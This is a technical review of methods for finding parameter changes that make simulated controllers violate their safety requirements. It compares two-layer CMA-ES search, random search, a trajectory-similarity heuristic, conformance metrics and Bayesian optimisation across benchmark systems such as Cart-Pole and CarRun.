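| Lunar Lander | The craft does not tip too far, and gets closer to its target as it descends | Wind, turbulence, gravity |
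| CarCircle | The car drives around a circle without crossing the walls on either side | Driving force, speed multiplier, steering multiplier |
| CarRun | The car stays between the boundaries and below the speed limit | Speed multiplier, steering multiplier |
| Adaptive cruise control | The car keeps a safe distance from the one ahead | Mass of the car, minimum and maximum acceleration of the car ahead |
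| Water tank | The error in the water level stays below a threshold | Rates of flow into and out of the tank |

Most of these parameters describe the controlled machine or its surroundings, but two in the cruise-control system describe another driver's behavior. Raising the limits on the leading car's acceleration makes that car change speed more abruptly, so the same controller has to follow a more aggressive driver.

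The controllers for the two car tasks come from earlier research on making safe reinforcement learning robust to corrupted observations. Zhang and colleagues describe them as more robust than controllers trained with the standard version of the algorithm. Resistance to false sensor readings may not help much when the readings are correct but the car responds differently to steering.

The preprint also included Toyota's fuel-control system and a lane-keeping system. Zhang and colleagues left lane keeping out of the experiments because it needed too much computation, a practical limit on a method that runs thousands of simulations.

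### One layer against two

Zhang and colleagues ran each search three times and gave both methods 10,000 simulations per run. The table shows the total number of violations over the three runs and the distance of the nearest one. The two-layer column is for plain CMA-ES, without the guidance from trajectory similarity that they also tested.

| System | One layer: violations | One layer: nearest | Two layers: violations | Two layers: nearest |
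|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 90 | 0.300 | 69 | 0.285 |
| Lunar Lander | none | – | 74 | 0.026 |
| CarCircle | 11 | 0.143 | 22 | 0.102 |
| CarRun | 25 | 0.191 | 68 | 0.161 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not tested | – | 43 | 0.110 |
| Water tank | 300 | 0.299 | 54 | 0.296 |

Cruise control has no one-layer result because the falsification tool could not represent the parameters. In the four systems where both methods found violations, the two-layer search's were closer to the nominal parameters, by 29 per cent in CarCircle, 16 per cent in CarRun, 5 per cent in Cart-Pole and 1 per cent in the water tank. If CarRun's ranges are the 30 and 0.6 inferred earlier, a distance of 0.161 corresponds to changing the speed multiplier alone by about 4.8 (24 per cent) or the steering multiplier alone by about 0.10 (19 per cent), so even the nearest violation is not a tiny change.

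Each minimum is the best of three runs, and the 2024 table does not show how much the runs varied. The preprint reports three CMA-ES runs separately. For Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander, CarCircle and cruise control, their violations add up to exactly the numbers in the 2024 table, and the average distances agree within rounding. Both sets of results almost certainly come from the same runs, all with two changing parameters.

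In CarCircle, the nearest violations in those three runs were at 0.16, 0.10 and 0.16, so only the second run beat the one-layer search's best of 0.143. In Cart-Pole, the distances were 0.30, 0.28 and 0.31, compared with a one-layer best of 0.300. The Lunar Lander result is much stronger, because all three two-layer runs found a violation within 0.08, while the one-layer search found none at any distance.

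The methods also differ in more than the number of layers. They may use different scores, and they use different optimisers on the four Python systems. There, PSY-TaLiRo used dual annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a poor region. Breach used CMA-ES, but only on the two Simulink systems. The water tank is therefore the only system where both methods used CMA-ES and both produced a result, and the two distances there are almost identical. To measure the benefit of the second layer alone, researchers would need to run a one-layer CMA-ES search that ranks violations by distance.

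### Why the violation counts are hard to compare

The one-layer search found 300 violations in the water tank and the two-layer search found 54, but the one-layer search wasn't necessarily more thorough, because it can try many more deviations. The two-layer search tries at most 300 deviations in three runs, so at least 18 per cent of those it tried were unsafe. The one-layer search can try a new deviation in every simulation, up to 30,000 in three runs. If Zhang and colleagues counted every failing simulation, its 300 violations are 1 per cent of that maximum. The count of exactly 300 might instead reflect a limit of 100 per run, but neither version of the 2024 paper mentions one.

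A large count of violations may also come from one failure found many times. Once an optimiser finds an unsafe region, it can sample hundreds of nearly identical settings there, differing only slightly in inflow rate, for example, and an engineer learns little from the repeats.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the two-layer search finds fewer violations because it takes more of its samples on the safe side of the boundary, where violations are rare. The results for Cart-Pole and the water tank fit this explanation, but in CarCircle, CarRun and Lunar Lander the two-layer search found more violations.

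The average distance is also a poor measure of a search's success. In CarRun, it was 0.249 for the one-layer search and 0.449 for the two-layer search, even though the two-layer search found the smaller minimum distance. The average includes violations from early rounds, when a search is still exploring widely, and an engineer looking for the smallest deviation can ignore those early violations.

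### Random search as a competitor

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues kept the lower layer the same and compared CMA-ES with uniform random sampling in the upper layer. They tested twelve combinations of system and controller, with three runs of 100 deviations for each method. Neither method found a violation in the two fuel-control combinations. In eight of the other ten, random sampling found more violations in total.

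CMA-ES usually found violations closer to the nominal parameters than random search did. For the learned Lunar Lander controller, the mean distances in the three runs were between 0.40 and 0.42 with random search and between 0.18 and 0.26 with CMA-ES. On Zhang and colleagues' 20-by-20 heat maps, the CMA-ES violations clustered along the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, while the random ones were scattered across the unsafe region.

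Part of the difference is geometric. If we scale two parameters so that each range has a width of 1, with the nominal setting in the middle, a circle of radius 0.1 around that setting covers about 3 per cent of the square, so about three of random search's 100 samples will fall there. With four parameters, the corresponding region covers only 0.05 per cent of the space, or one sample in 2,000. CMA-ES can concentrate its samples in a promising area once it has found one.

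The experiments with more parameters broadly support this. For the learned controller in the four-parameter Cart-Pole, random search had mean distances of 0.56 to 0.62, and CMA-ES had 0.44 to 0.46. But CMA-ES was erratic with the classical controller for the same system. Its three runs found 0, 8 and 48 violations, while random search found 18, 12 and 10. An engineer who did only the first CMA-ES run might have concluded that the controller was safe throughout the range.

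A mean over many violations does not show which method found the nearest one. In the two-parameter Cart-Pole with a learned controller, random sampling in the upper layer found its nearest violation at a distance of 0.26, closer than any that CMA-ES found. It also reached 0.13 in CarCircle and 0.05 in Lunar Lander. All three results beat the 2024 one-layer baseline, so the improvement probably owes much to testing each deviation thoroughly and less to choosing deviations with CMA-ES. The exception is the water tank, where random search got no closer than 0.34 and the one-layer search reached 0.299.

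Because random search samples the range evenly, the proportion of its samples that fail also gives an estimate of how much of the range is unsafe. In CarRun, 88 of 300 random deviations caused a violation, which suggests that about 29 per cent of the range is unsafe. The CMA-ES counts can't give this estimate because the algorithm chooses where to sample.

### Where CMA-ES struggled

Adaptive cruise control was almost entirely safe with a classical controller. The controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the system. Random search found one violation in 300 attempts. CMA-ES found five, with at least one in every run, so it was better at locating a small unsafe region. All five were at distances between 0.64 and 0.71, close to the furthest corner of the range. The search can therefore find a rare failure, but a designer would have little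 reason to worry about such large deviations.

Cart-Pole with a PID controller was difficult for a different reason. A PID controller sets its output from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The heat map for this controller had a broad safe region where every setting received the same high value, with a sudden drop at the edge. When most candidates have the same γ, ranking them doesn't help CMA-ES find the unsafe region. Its mean distances in the three runs were 0.45, 0.56 and 0.54, compared with 0.54, 0.53 and 0.58 for random search. Random search also found the nearest violation, at a distance of 0.38.

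A score that added distance for safe deviations would break these ties, but it would favour settings near the nominal one and pull the search away from the edge. Averaged versions of STL might be more useful, because they can distinguish between runs with the same lowest margin.

### Learned and classical controllers

In four of the preprint's systems, the searches found violations for both a classical and a learned controller. The parameter ranges are the same for both controllers within each system, so their distances are comparable. The table combines the results for two parameters. It gives the share of random deviations that caused a violation and the distance of the nearest violation that either search method found.

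| System | Classical: share unsafe | Classical: nearest | Learned: share unsafe | Learned: nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 9% | 0.38 | 22% | 0.26 |
| Lunar Lander | 24% | 0.03 | 33% | 0.03 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.3% | 0.64 | 18% | 0.11 |
| Water tank | 36% | 0.06 | 30% | 0.30 |

The classical controllers were safe over more of the range in three systems, as Zhang and colleagues also observed in their heat maps. The water tank showed the opposite pattern. Its PID controller failed after a change of 0.06, while the nearest violation for the learned controller was five times as far away. In Lunar Lander, both kinds of controller had a violation very close to the nominal parameters, although they differed in how much of the range was unsafe.

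The water tank is also where the learned controller's margin fell suddenly near one inflow rate, so a controller can fail abruptly and still tolerate larger changes than a smoother one.

The heat maps only moderately support the claim that learned controllers fail more abruptly. The cruise-control map shows a sharp drop for the learned controller when the maximum acceleration of the car ahead is about 0.17, and the learned Cart-Pole controller had local fluctuations. But the sudden drop that hindered CMA-ES in Cart-Pole occurred with a classical controller. Each square on a map covers 5 per cent of each parameter's range, so a steep slope within one square looks the same as a jump. The nearest Lunar Lander violation in the 2024 table, at 0.026, is about half a square's width from the nominal setting, so such a map could easily miss it.

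There is only one controller of each kind for each system, and the result may depend on how well each was tuned. A PID controller with different settings might tolerate larger changes in the tank's inflow. To compare the two kinds fairly, researchers would need to train several learned controllers and tune several classical ones with similar effort.

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing controllers whose safety margin declines gradually, and mention Lipschitz continuity as a way to express this. A margin is Lipschitz continuous if its values at any two settings differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them. If the worst-case margin at δ₀ is 0.3 and L is 1, every deviation within a distance of 0.3 must be safe. A proven value of L would therefore guarantee safety within some distance of δ₀, which a search can't do. L is hard to prove for a black-box system because a finite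 set of simulations can miss the region where the margin changes fastest.

### When the lower layer misses the worst run

All of these results depend on the lower layer finding the worst trajectory, or at least a violation if one exists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not do so reliably. The lower layer returns the lowest value among the runs it has tried, so γ can be higher than the true minimum Γ but never lower. It may therefore classify an unsafe deviation as safe, but any violation it reports did happen in the simulator.

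Missed violations make the controller look more tolerant than it is. The reported minimum distance may be too large, and the heat maps may show too large a safe region. An error can also misdirect the upper layer's search. If a nearby deviation has a true value of −0.01 but the lower layer finds only 0.02, CMA-ES may rank that deviation below a more distant violation and move its search centre away from it.

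Such mistakes are most likely near the boundary, where the smallest violating deviations lie. Many starting states may lead to failure far inside the unsafe region, so almost any search will find one there, but perhaps only a few do near the boundary. If 1 per cent of starting states cause a violation, 100 random starts miss all of them 37 per cent of the time, and this rises to 90 per cent if only 0.1 per cent do. CMA-ES can do better if the margin falls steadily towards the bad starting states, but it can also settle in the wrong region and do worse than random sampling.

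To reduce the effect on their comparison, Zhang and colleagues used the same lower-layer algorithm, settings and budget throughout. CMA-ES still probably encounters more of the difficult cases than random search, because it samples more often near the boundary. The same budget also doesn't ensure equal accuracy across systems, since 100 simulations may be enough for a water tank but too few for a car with many possible starting states.

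An engineer can check for missed violations by repeating the lower-layer search from new random starting points with more simulations. Rechecking ten deviations with 1,000 simulations each would take as many as the whole original search. The best deviations to recheck have a small positive γ and lie closer to δ₀ than the nearest known violation, because only a closer violation would reduce the minimum distance.

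## Using trajectory similarity to guide the search

Two deviations can lead to very different runs with nearly the same STL robustness value, so CMA-ES has little basis for choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the upper layer a second number for each deviation, which measures how closely the deviation's worst-case trajectory resembles the one at the nominal parameters.

### How the similarity score works

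For each deviation δ, the lower layer returns the lowest STL robustness value it found, γ, and the trajectory that produced it, Tr_δ. The program also needs the worst-case trajectory at the nominal parameters, Tr_δ₀. It treats both as long lists of numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

dist(δ) = (Tr_δ · Tr_δ₀) / (‖Tr_δ‖ ‖Tr_δ₀‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Despite the name "dist", a high value means the trajectories are alike. The calculation takes little extra computation because the lower layer has already simulated the trajectory at δ.

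In the published version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues add this similarity to γ when calculating the deviation's score v. If the score has no other terms, v = γ + dist(δ). The upper layer looks for low scores, so it favours deviations with a small safety margin and an unfamiliar worst run.

The argument is that a controller trained at δ₀ overfits to that system. If the parameters change only slightly, its worst run should look much like its worst run at δ₀, and less so as the change grows. Low similarity would then show that the controller is in conditions its training did not prepare it for, even if the safety margin has barely changed.

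Behaviour will probably change with the parameters, but unusual behaviour is not always unsafe. A controller that corrects its errors well may take a new route and still stay in the middle of the avenue. Another may repeat its usual manoeuvre but steer slightly too much and cross the boundary.

### The CarRun example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the two CarRun deviations of similar size, δ₁ = [16.566, 0.409] and δ₂ = [15.136, 0.447].

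| Deviation | Distance from δ₀ | Lowest STL robustness value | Similarity | Sum of value and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.900 | 1.030 |
| δ₂ | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.995 | 1.120 |

The similarities correspond to angles of about 26 degrees for δ₁ and 6 degrees for δ₂. By STL robustness alone, δ₂ ranks first because it has the smaller margin, and it is also slightly closer to the nominal parameters. Adding the similarity puts δ₁ first. Zhang and colleagues prefer this order and suggest that the direction of δ₁ "might more likely lead to a violation".

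The example does not show that they are right, because neither deviation caused a violation and they do not report what happens further along either direction. They could have doubled each change, to [13.132, 0.318] and [10.272, 0.394], and run the lower layer at those settings and at a few points on the way. If the car failed at a smaller deviation in the direction of δ₁ than in the other direction, the similarity would have been a useful guide for the search in this case.

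A broader test would use the 20-by-20 grid from the paper's heat maps. If similarity is a useful guide, then among safe squares at the same distance from δ₀ and with similar margins, those with lower similarity should lie closer to the unsafe region. The paper has no such comparison.

The researchers also point out that the two similarities differ much more than the two STL robustness values. The differences are 0.095 and 0.005, a ratio of 19 to 1, but the cosine similarity has no units, while the STL robustness value has the units of the requirement. If the robustness values are in metres and an engineer converts them to centimetres, the sums become 13.900 for δ₁ and 13.495 for δ₂, and δ₂ is ahead again. To make the sum meaningful, the engineer would have to decide how much similarity is worth a given amount of robustness.

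### The pull away from small changes

If trajectory similarity falls as deviations grow, as the overfitting argument assumes, a search that favors low similarity will also tend to favor large deviations. This conflicts with the aim of finding the smallest deviation that makes the controller fail. Zhang and colleagues say that the score also reflects whether a deviation is close to the nominal parameters, which would counter this tendency, but they give no formula for this part of the score.

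Suppose the score has no such part. A deviation very close to δ₀ that barely violates the requirement, with γ = −0.02 and a similarity of 0.98, would score 0.96. A much larger but safe deviation, with γ = 0.05 and a similarity of only 0.50, would score 0.55. The upper layer would rank the safe deviation above the violation that the engineer wants to find. The program would still record the violation, but it would draw its next candidates further from δ₀.

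Similarity is more informative for comparing deviations of about the same size, such as δ₁ and δ₂. One could divide the loss of similarity by the distance, which gives 0.53 for δ₁ and 0.03 for δ₂. Another option is to keep scoring violations by distance alone and give each safe deviation a score of 10 + γ + dist(δ). The preference for larger deviations would then affect only the ranking of safe candidates, where the search still needs guidance on direction.

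### Results against plain CMA-ES

Zhang and colleagues tested the heuristic on the same six systems, with three runs of 100 deviations each. The search differed from plain CMA-ES only in the upper layer's score. Each cell gives the result without the heuristic, then with it.

| System | Violations | Nearest violation | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 69 → 79 | 0.285 → 0.256 | 0.449 → 0.417 |
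| Lunar Lander | 74 → 84 | 0.026 → 0.020 | 0.222 → 0.293 |
| CarCircle | 22 → 57 | 0.102 → 0.068 | 0.219 → 0.454 |
| CarRun | 68 → 109 | 0.161 → 0.156 | 0.449 → 0.399 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 43 → 110 | 0.110 → 0.138 | 0.323 → 0.415 |
| Water tank | 54 → 45 | 0.296 → 0.319 | 0.454 → 0.533 |

The heuristic found a nearer violation in four of the six systems. The distance fell by 33 per cent in CarCircle, 23 per cent in Lunar Lander, 10 per cent in Cart-Pole and 3 per cent in CarRun. The nearest violation was 25 per cent further away in cruise control and 8 per cent further away in the water tank. The heuristic also found more violations in five systems, and the average distance rose in four.

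The search's tendency to move away from δ₀ is clearest in cruise control. It found more than twice as many violations as plain CMA-ES, but they were larger on average and the nearest one was further from δ₀. Plain CMA-ES would have been the better choice for an engineer looking for the smallest dangerous change.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger average distances to more exploration of violations, and take the higher violation counts as a sign that low similarity leads to violations. But in a system where large changes usually cause failure, moving the search away from δ₀ by any method would find more violations. In CarCircle, the average distance doubled to 0.454, slightly more than the average of about 0.42 in their earlier experiments with random sampling in the upper layer. Random sampling also found 98 violations there, compared with 57 for the heuristic.

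The paper does not test how much the trajectories contribute by replacing the similarity with a simple bonus for parameter distance. If that bonus produced as many violations at equally small distances, comparing trajectories would add nothing. The results on Cart-Pole and CarRun are the best evidence that similarity does more than move the search toward larger parameter changes, because the number of violations rose there while both the nearest and the average distance fell.

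### What three runs can establish

Zhang and colleagues do not give the individual results for the heuristic or report a significance test. If the two methods were equally good, each would have an even chance of producing the best of the six runs on a given system. The heuristic would then produce the best run on at least four of the six systems 34 per cent of the time. It found more violations on five of the six systems, and equally good methods would give it the lead on at least five 11 per cent of the time.

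Three runs per method are too few for a convincing test on any single system. Even if all three runs with the heuristic had beaten all three without it, a standard rank test would give a one-sided p-value of 0.05 and a two-sided p-value of 0.10. Counting violations does not solve this, because one lucky run can add dozens of near-duplicates.

The plain CMA-ES runs from the researchers' earlier experiments give some idea of how much results vary between runs. In CarCircle, the heuristic's 0.068 is better than all three plain runs. In cruise control, the plain runs found their nearest violations at 0.13, 0.11 and 0.17. The heuristic's best of 0.138 falls inside that range, so its apparent failure there may be bad luck.

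The small improvement in CarRun looks no more reliable. An earlier set of three plain runs, possibly with slightly different settings, reached 0.14, closer than the heuristic's 0.156. The CarCircle result is the most promising of the six, but it still depends on the best of three runs.

Twenty runs of each method would be enough to properly compare their typical nearest distances. At 10,000 simulations per run, this would take 400,000 simulations for each system, which is practical for Cart-Pole but would take a long time with a slow vehicle model.

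### Where the cosine misleads

Suppose a car's sideways positions at three moments are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, with the boundary at 1. With a higher steering gain, they become 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Each position is multiplied by 2.5, so the cosine similarity between the two trajectories is exactly 1, even though the second car has crossed the boundary. This is a problem for a search over multipliers, because a change in gain can enlarge a movement without altering its shape. The STL robustness value falls from 0.4 to −0.5, which indicates the violation, but the similarity adds no useful information.

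The cosine can also change greatly when the danger stays the same. Cars that drive 0.1 to the left and 0.1 to the right of the centre have the same margin of 0.9, but the cosine of their sideways positions is −1. Such a jump could easily happen in a symmetrical avenue, where the worst runs on the left and right may be almost equally bad, so a tiny parameter change could switch which one the lower layer returns.

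The lower layer's randomness causes a similar problem. Two searches at the same parameters can return different trajectories, perhaps from different starting states, so the similarity may be below 1 even when the car has not changed. Running the search ten times at δ₀, which would take 1,000 simulations, would show how large this effect is. If the similarity between those ten trajectories often fell to 0.90, the difference between δ₁ and δ₂ would mean very little. Zhang and colleagues do not report this check.

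Coordinates with large values can hide differences in smaller ones when trajectories are compared by cosine similarity. Suppose the car's forward positions are 10, 20 and 30 metres in both systems, while its sideways positions are 0.1, 0 and −0.1 metres in the nominal system and 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres in the changed one. The cosine of the sideways positions alone is −0.38, which correctly indicates very different paths. With the forward positions included, it rises to 0.999. Dividing each coordinate by its typical variation or comparing only the quantities in the safety requirement would reduce this effect.

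The formula also requires two lists of equal length, but a Cart-Pole run can end early when the pole falls. Suppose the nominal run is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and the changed run ends after two steps, giving (0.2, 0.2). Cutting the longer run to two steps gives a cosine of 1, while filling the shorter one with zeros gives 0.71. Cutting also discards the steps that the changed system never reached, which may be the most important difference. The paper does not explain how its software handles unequal lengths.

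### Distances that limit the change in safety margin

The simplest alternative to cosine similarity is the largest gap between two runs at any single moment. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) uses this distance to measure conformance, or how closely the behaviour of two systems agrees. The STL robustness values of two runs can differ by at most this distance, a useful bound that cosine similarity does not provide.

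The property follows from the definition of the STL robustness value. If the sideways position moves by 0.3, the margin C₁ − |y| changes by at most 0.3. Taking the lowest or highest of several margins cannot make this change larger. So if a run has a margin of 0.5 and no point on it moves by more than 0.3, its new margin is at least 0.2 and the run stays safe. In the steering example, the largest gap is 0.9, and the margin falls by exactly 0.9.

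Qin and colleagues extend this to systems with randomness. Suppose 95 per cent of nominal runs have a margin of at least 0.5, and the gap between nominal and changed runs with the same input is at most 0.3 in 95 per cent of pairs. Then at least 90 per cent of the changed system's runs have a margin of at least 0.2, because the two groups of exceptions together make up at most 10 per cent.

They estimate the bound on the gap from simulated pairs. With 1,000 pairs and a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent, they take the 951st smallest gap. For a simple model of a steered car, 50 pairs gave a bound of 0.783, which held for 98.7 per cent of test pairs, and 1,000 pairs gave a bound of 0.716, which held for 95.6 per cent. The larger sample therefore mainly made the estimate less cautious.

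This guarantee doesn't help much in the two-layer search, because the lower layer has already simulated the changed system and can calculate its margins directly. It is more useful when engineers must check many requirements after each change to a model, since they can measure the gap once and apply it to all of them. A large gap does not prove that a change is dangerous either, since a car that used to drive near the boundary and now drives down the middle has a large gap but is safer.

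Qin and colleagues argue against measures that compare the two systems' probability distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance, because two systems can have identical distributions while individual pairs of runs are far apart. That objection matters less in a search for unsafe parameters, because two systems with the same distribution of runs are equally safe.

Comparing runs moment by moment exaggerates differences in timing. Dynamic time warping avoids this by matching each step of one run with one or more steps of the other, in order, so that the total difference is as small as possible. It also works with runs of unequal length. The table compares it with the other measures on three pairs of sideways paths, again with the boundary at 1.

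| Nominal path | Changed path | Safety margin | Cosine | Largest gap | Time-warping total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.4 → −0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.9 → 0.9 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the first change causes a violation, but that pair of trajectories has the highest cosine similarity. The other two measures correctly give it the largest difference. In the last pair, the car makes the same movement one step later, and the time-warping distance is zero. Ignoring the delay makes sense when the requirement is to stay inside a boundary, but not when there is a deadline. A car that brakes two seconds late can also have a distance of zero from one that stops on time.

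The Skorokhod metric also allows one run to be stretched or compressed in time, but the distance can never be smaller than the largest time shift used. If the steps in the last example are 0.1 seconds apart, the delay counts as a distance of 0.1. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) proves that a broad class of temporal-logic properties carries over from one system to another when the Skorokhod distance between them is small. It also presents a tool that uses optimisation to find inputs on which two systems disagree. In the steered-car experiment by Qin and colleagues, the Skorokhod bound from 3,000 pairs was 0.662, 7 per cent below the bound of 0.712 for the largest gap, so timing evidently explained little of the difference between the two systems.

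### Training a network to recognise the changed system

The distances above use a fixed formula, but a neural network can also learn which differences distinguish two systems. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, developed such a method for choosing the simulator settings on which to train a controller. The usual approach, domain randomization, draws the settings uniformly from a range. Their method concentrates on settings where the controller behaves differently from how it behaves in a reference simulator with default parameters. It repeats four steps:

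1. A group of 10 or 15 small learned programs proposes parameter settings. The training rule pushes the programs apart so that they do not all propose the same ones.
2. The current controller runs in each changed simulator and in the reference simulator.
3. A network called a discriminator examines each step of the changed runs, consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It estimates the probability that the step came from a changed simulator, and the program averages its outputs over the run.
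4. The proposing programs earn more reward when the discriminator recognises their runs more confidently. The controller then trains on the changed runs, and the discriminator trains on both kinds.

The reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's probability. At a probability of 0.5, when the discriminator does no better than chance, the reward is −0.69. At 0.9 it is −0.11, and at 1 it reaches its maximum of zero. Because the discriminator scores single steps, runs of different lengths don't need to be aligned. It can also learn to use a small sideways movement that would barely change the cosine similarity when the forward coordinate is large.

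An experiment with Lunar Lander gives some evidence that differences in behaviour reveal weaknesses. Mehta and colleagues varied the strength of the main engine between 8 and 20 (the default is 13). For the first 650,000 training steps, the method sampled the range almost evenly. It then concentrated on strong engines, where the controller was performing poorly. Once the controller had improved there, the method moved to weak engines, which make landing harder. A later paper, *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020), describes different behaviour in the two simulators as a sign of "a probable weakness in the policy". *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* (2020) likewise treats the discriminator's reward as a measure of difficulty.

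Like the cosine heuristic, the method tends to propose parameters near the edge of the allowed range. In their first experiments, Mehta and colleagues let the engine strength vary between 6 and 20, and the proposals clustered at the weak end. Below a strength of about 8, the lander almost always hits the ground too fast, so the controller had little to learn there and training produced a poor policy. They had to narrow the range by hand. They saw this as a useful warning about badly chosen ranges, but a search for the smallest violating deviation would have wasted its evaluations in the wrong part of the range.

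Using a discriminator to test a finished controller would also make scores from different stages of the search hard to compare. During training, the controller adapts to the changed settings, so its runs become harder to recognise and the search moves to other settings. A finished controller does not adapt, so the discriminator would keep improving and score later deviations higher than equally unusual earlier ones. To compare them fairly, the program would have to rescore all the stored runs with the same version of the discriminator.

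The discriminator may also detect a parameter change with certainty long before the change is dangerous. Suppose a command moves the nominal car 0.10 metres but moves a car with a lower speed multiplier only 0.09 metres. In a simulator without randomness, a good discriminator could identify the slower car from a single step, even if that car is safer.

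## Bayesian optimisation and cheaper simulators

CMA-ES ranks each batch of candidates, uses the ranking to shift its sampling distribution, and then discards the scores. Bayesian optimisation keeps every result and fits a statistical model to all of them. The model predicts the STL robustness value at untested settings and estimates how far off each prediction might be. An acquisition rule then picks the next setting by balancing low predicted robustness against high uncertainty. The program simulates that setting, adds the result to the model and repeats the process. Fitting the model and choosing each setting take extra computation, so the method is mainly useful when simulations are slow.

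### One step in one dimension

The usual model is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown values at any set of settings as jointly Gaussian random variables. A function known as the kernel gives the covariance between the values at two settings x and x′. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where s is the typical size of the values and ℓ is the distance over which they stay similar. After the program has tried several settings and recorded the results y, its prediction at a new setting x has mean m(x) and variance v(x):

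m(x) = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

v(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Here the vector k holds the covariances between x and the settings already tried, K holds the covariances among those settings, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of any noise. A common acquisition rule picks the x that minimises the lower confidence bound, m(x) − b√v(x). A larger b makes the search favour settings where the prediction is less certain.

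Suppose a tester of the CarRun controller increases only the steering multiplier and measures the change as a share of the multiplier's range, so 0.5 is the largest possible increase. The robustness value is 0.30 with no change and 0.10 at a change of 0.4. The formulas give these predictions for three candidates, with s = 0.2, ℓ = 0.2, b = 2 and no noise.

| Change in steering | Predicted value | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
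|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.214 | 0.119 | −0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.148 | 0.084 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.093 | −0.12 |

The rule gives 0.5 as the next setting to test. If the result there is −0.05, the search has found a violation with the third setting tested, though at the far end of the range.

In a two-layer search, each of these results would come from 100 simulations in the lower layer. The studies below use a single layer and treat starting states and physical parameters as one list of unknowns.

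### Modelling each part of a requirement separately

The kernel above assumes that the robustness value varies smoothly. But when a requirement joins two conditions with "and", its robustness is the smaller of their two values, so it has a sharp corner wherever the other value becomes the smaller one. A smooth curve fitted to a few points rounds off this corner, and the lowest value may be there.

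Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, illustrate the problem with a single unknown, w, between 0 and 10. The task is to minimise the larger of sin(w) + 0.65 and cos(w) + 0.65. The minimum is −0.057, at w ≈ 3.93, where the two curves cross. Only about 1.6 per cent of the range gives a negative value.

They ran the search 15 times, each with five random starting samples and 50 further steps. With one Gaussian process for the sine and another for the cosine, the search settled on the minimum in about five steps every time. With a single process for the larger of the two, it needed more than 35 steps and missed the minimum in five of the 15 runs. Fifty random samples would hit the negative region 54 per cent of the time, so the single process was not much better than random sampling.

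Their method applies the same idea to a safety requirement, represented as a tree with a smooth function, or predicate, at each leaf and a minimum or maximum at each branch. It fits one Gaussian process to each predicate, calculates a lower confidence bound for each, and combines these bounds through the tree. In CarRun, for example, one process would predict the smallest distance to the boundary during a run, and another the smallest margin below the speed limit. Suppose the predicted distance is 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the predicted speed margin is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.30. At b = 2, the lower bounds are 0.20 and −0.10. Because the requirement joins the two predicates with "and", the combined bound is the smaller value, −0.10. The search therefore accounts for the possibility that the car might exceed the speed limit, even though the predicted speed margin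 is the larger of the two predictions.

This removes only some of the corners. Ghosh and colleagues' logic has no time operators, so each predicate has to summarise a whole run, for example by the closest approach to an obstacle. This minimum over time can have a corner where the closest moment switches from one part of the run to another. Using a separate Gaussian process for each margin at each time step would avoid this, but a 500-step CarRun simulation would need 1,000 of them. A two-layer search adds another minimum, over starting states.

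### Results on simulated controllers

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on three control tasks, repeating each experiment ten times. In the first, a car with a simple linear controller starts at 3 metres per second and must stop before an obstacle 5 metres away. The 100 unknowns are the sensor's readings of the obstacle's position, one for each time step, which can be wrong by up to half a metre. The other two tasks, Reacher and Mountain Car, use learned controllers. In Reacher, a robot arm must reach a target or at least avoid unnecessary rotation, and in Mountain Car, a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. The table gives the average of the lowest values found. The Mountain Car figures are for a controller trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

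| Task | Unknowns | Separate models | One model | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 100 | −0.0138 | same as separate | −0.0067 |
| Reacher | 6 | −0.1283 | −0.1212 | not given |
| Mountain Car | 5 | −0.5435 | −0.3902 | −0.0438 |

The braking requirement has only one predicate, so it could not be split. In Reacher, random sampling found no violations in three of the ten runs. In Mountain Car, separate models found far more violations than either alternative. The single model found fewer than random sampling, which is hard to reconcile with random sampling's much milder average value. The printed figure for that average, −0.04379, may be a misprint for −0.4379.

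The Mountain Car result is the strongest evidence for splitting a requirement, because using a badly fitting model there was worse than using no model. None of the experiments includes CMA-ES or another evolutionary search, so they cannot show that Bayesian optimisation is better overall.

### What it takes to verify a controller

Ghosh and colleagues also claim that their method can verify a controller as well as falsify it. If the lowest combined bound over the whole range is above zero, the controller is safe throughout that range with probability at least 1 − p. For this to hold with q predicates, the weight b must be

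b = B₁ + … + B_q + 4σ√(1 + ln(1/p) + I₁ + … + I_q).

Each I measures how much information the results so far carry about one predicate, and the program can calculate it. Each B is an upper limit on the predicate's norm in the kernel's function space, so it roughly limits how large and wavy the predicate can be. The tester has to supply B, but nobody knows it for a black-box simulator. If the chosen B is too small, the certificate may be false.

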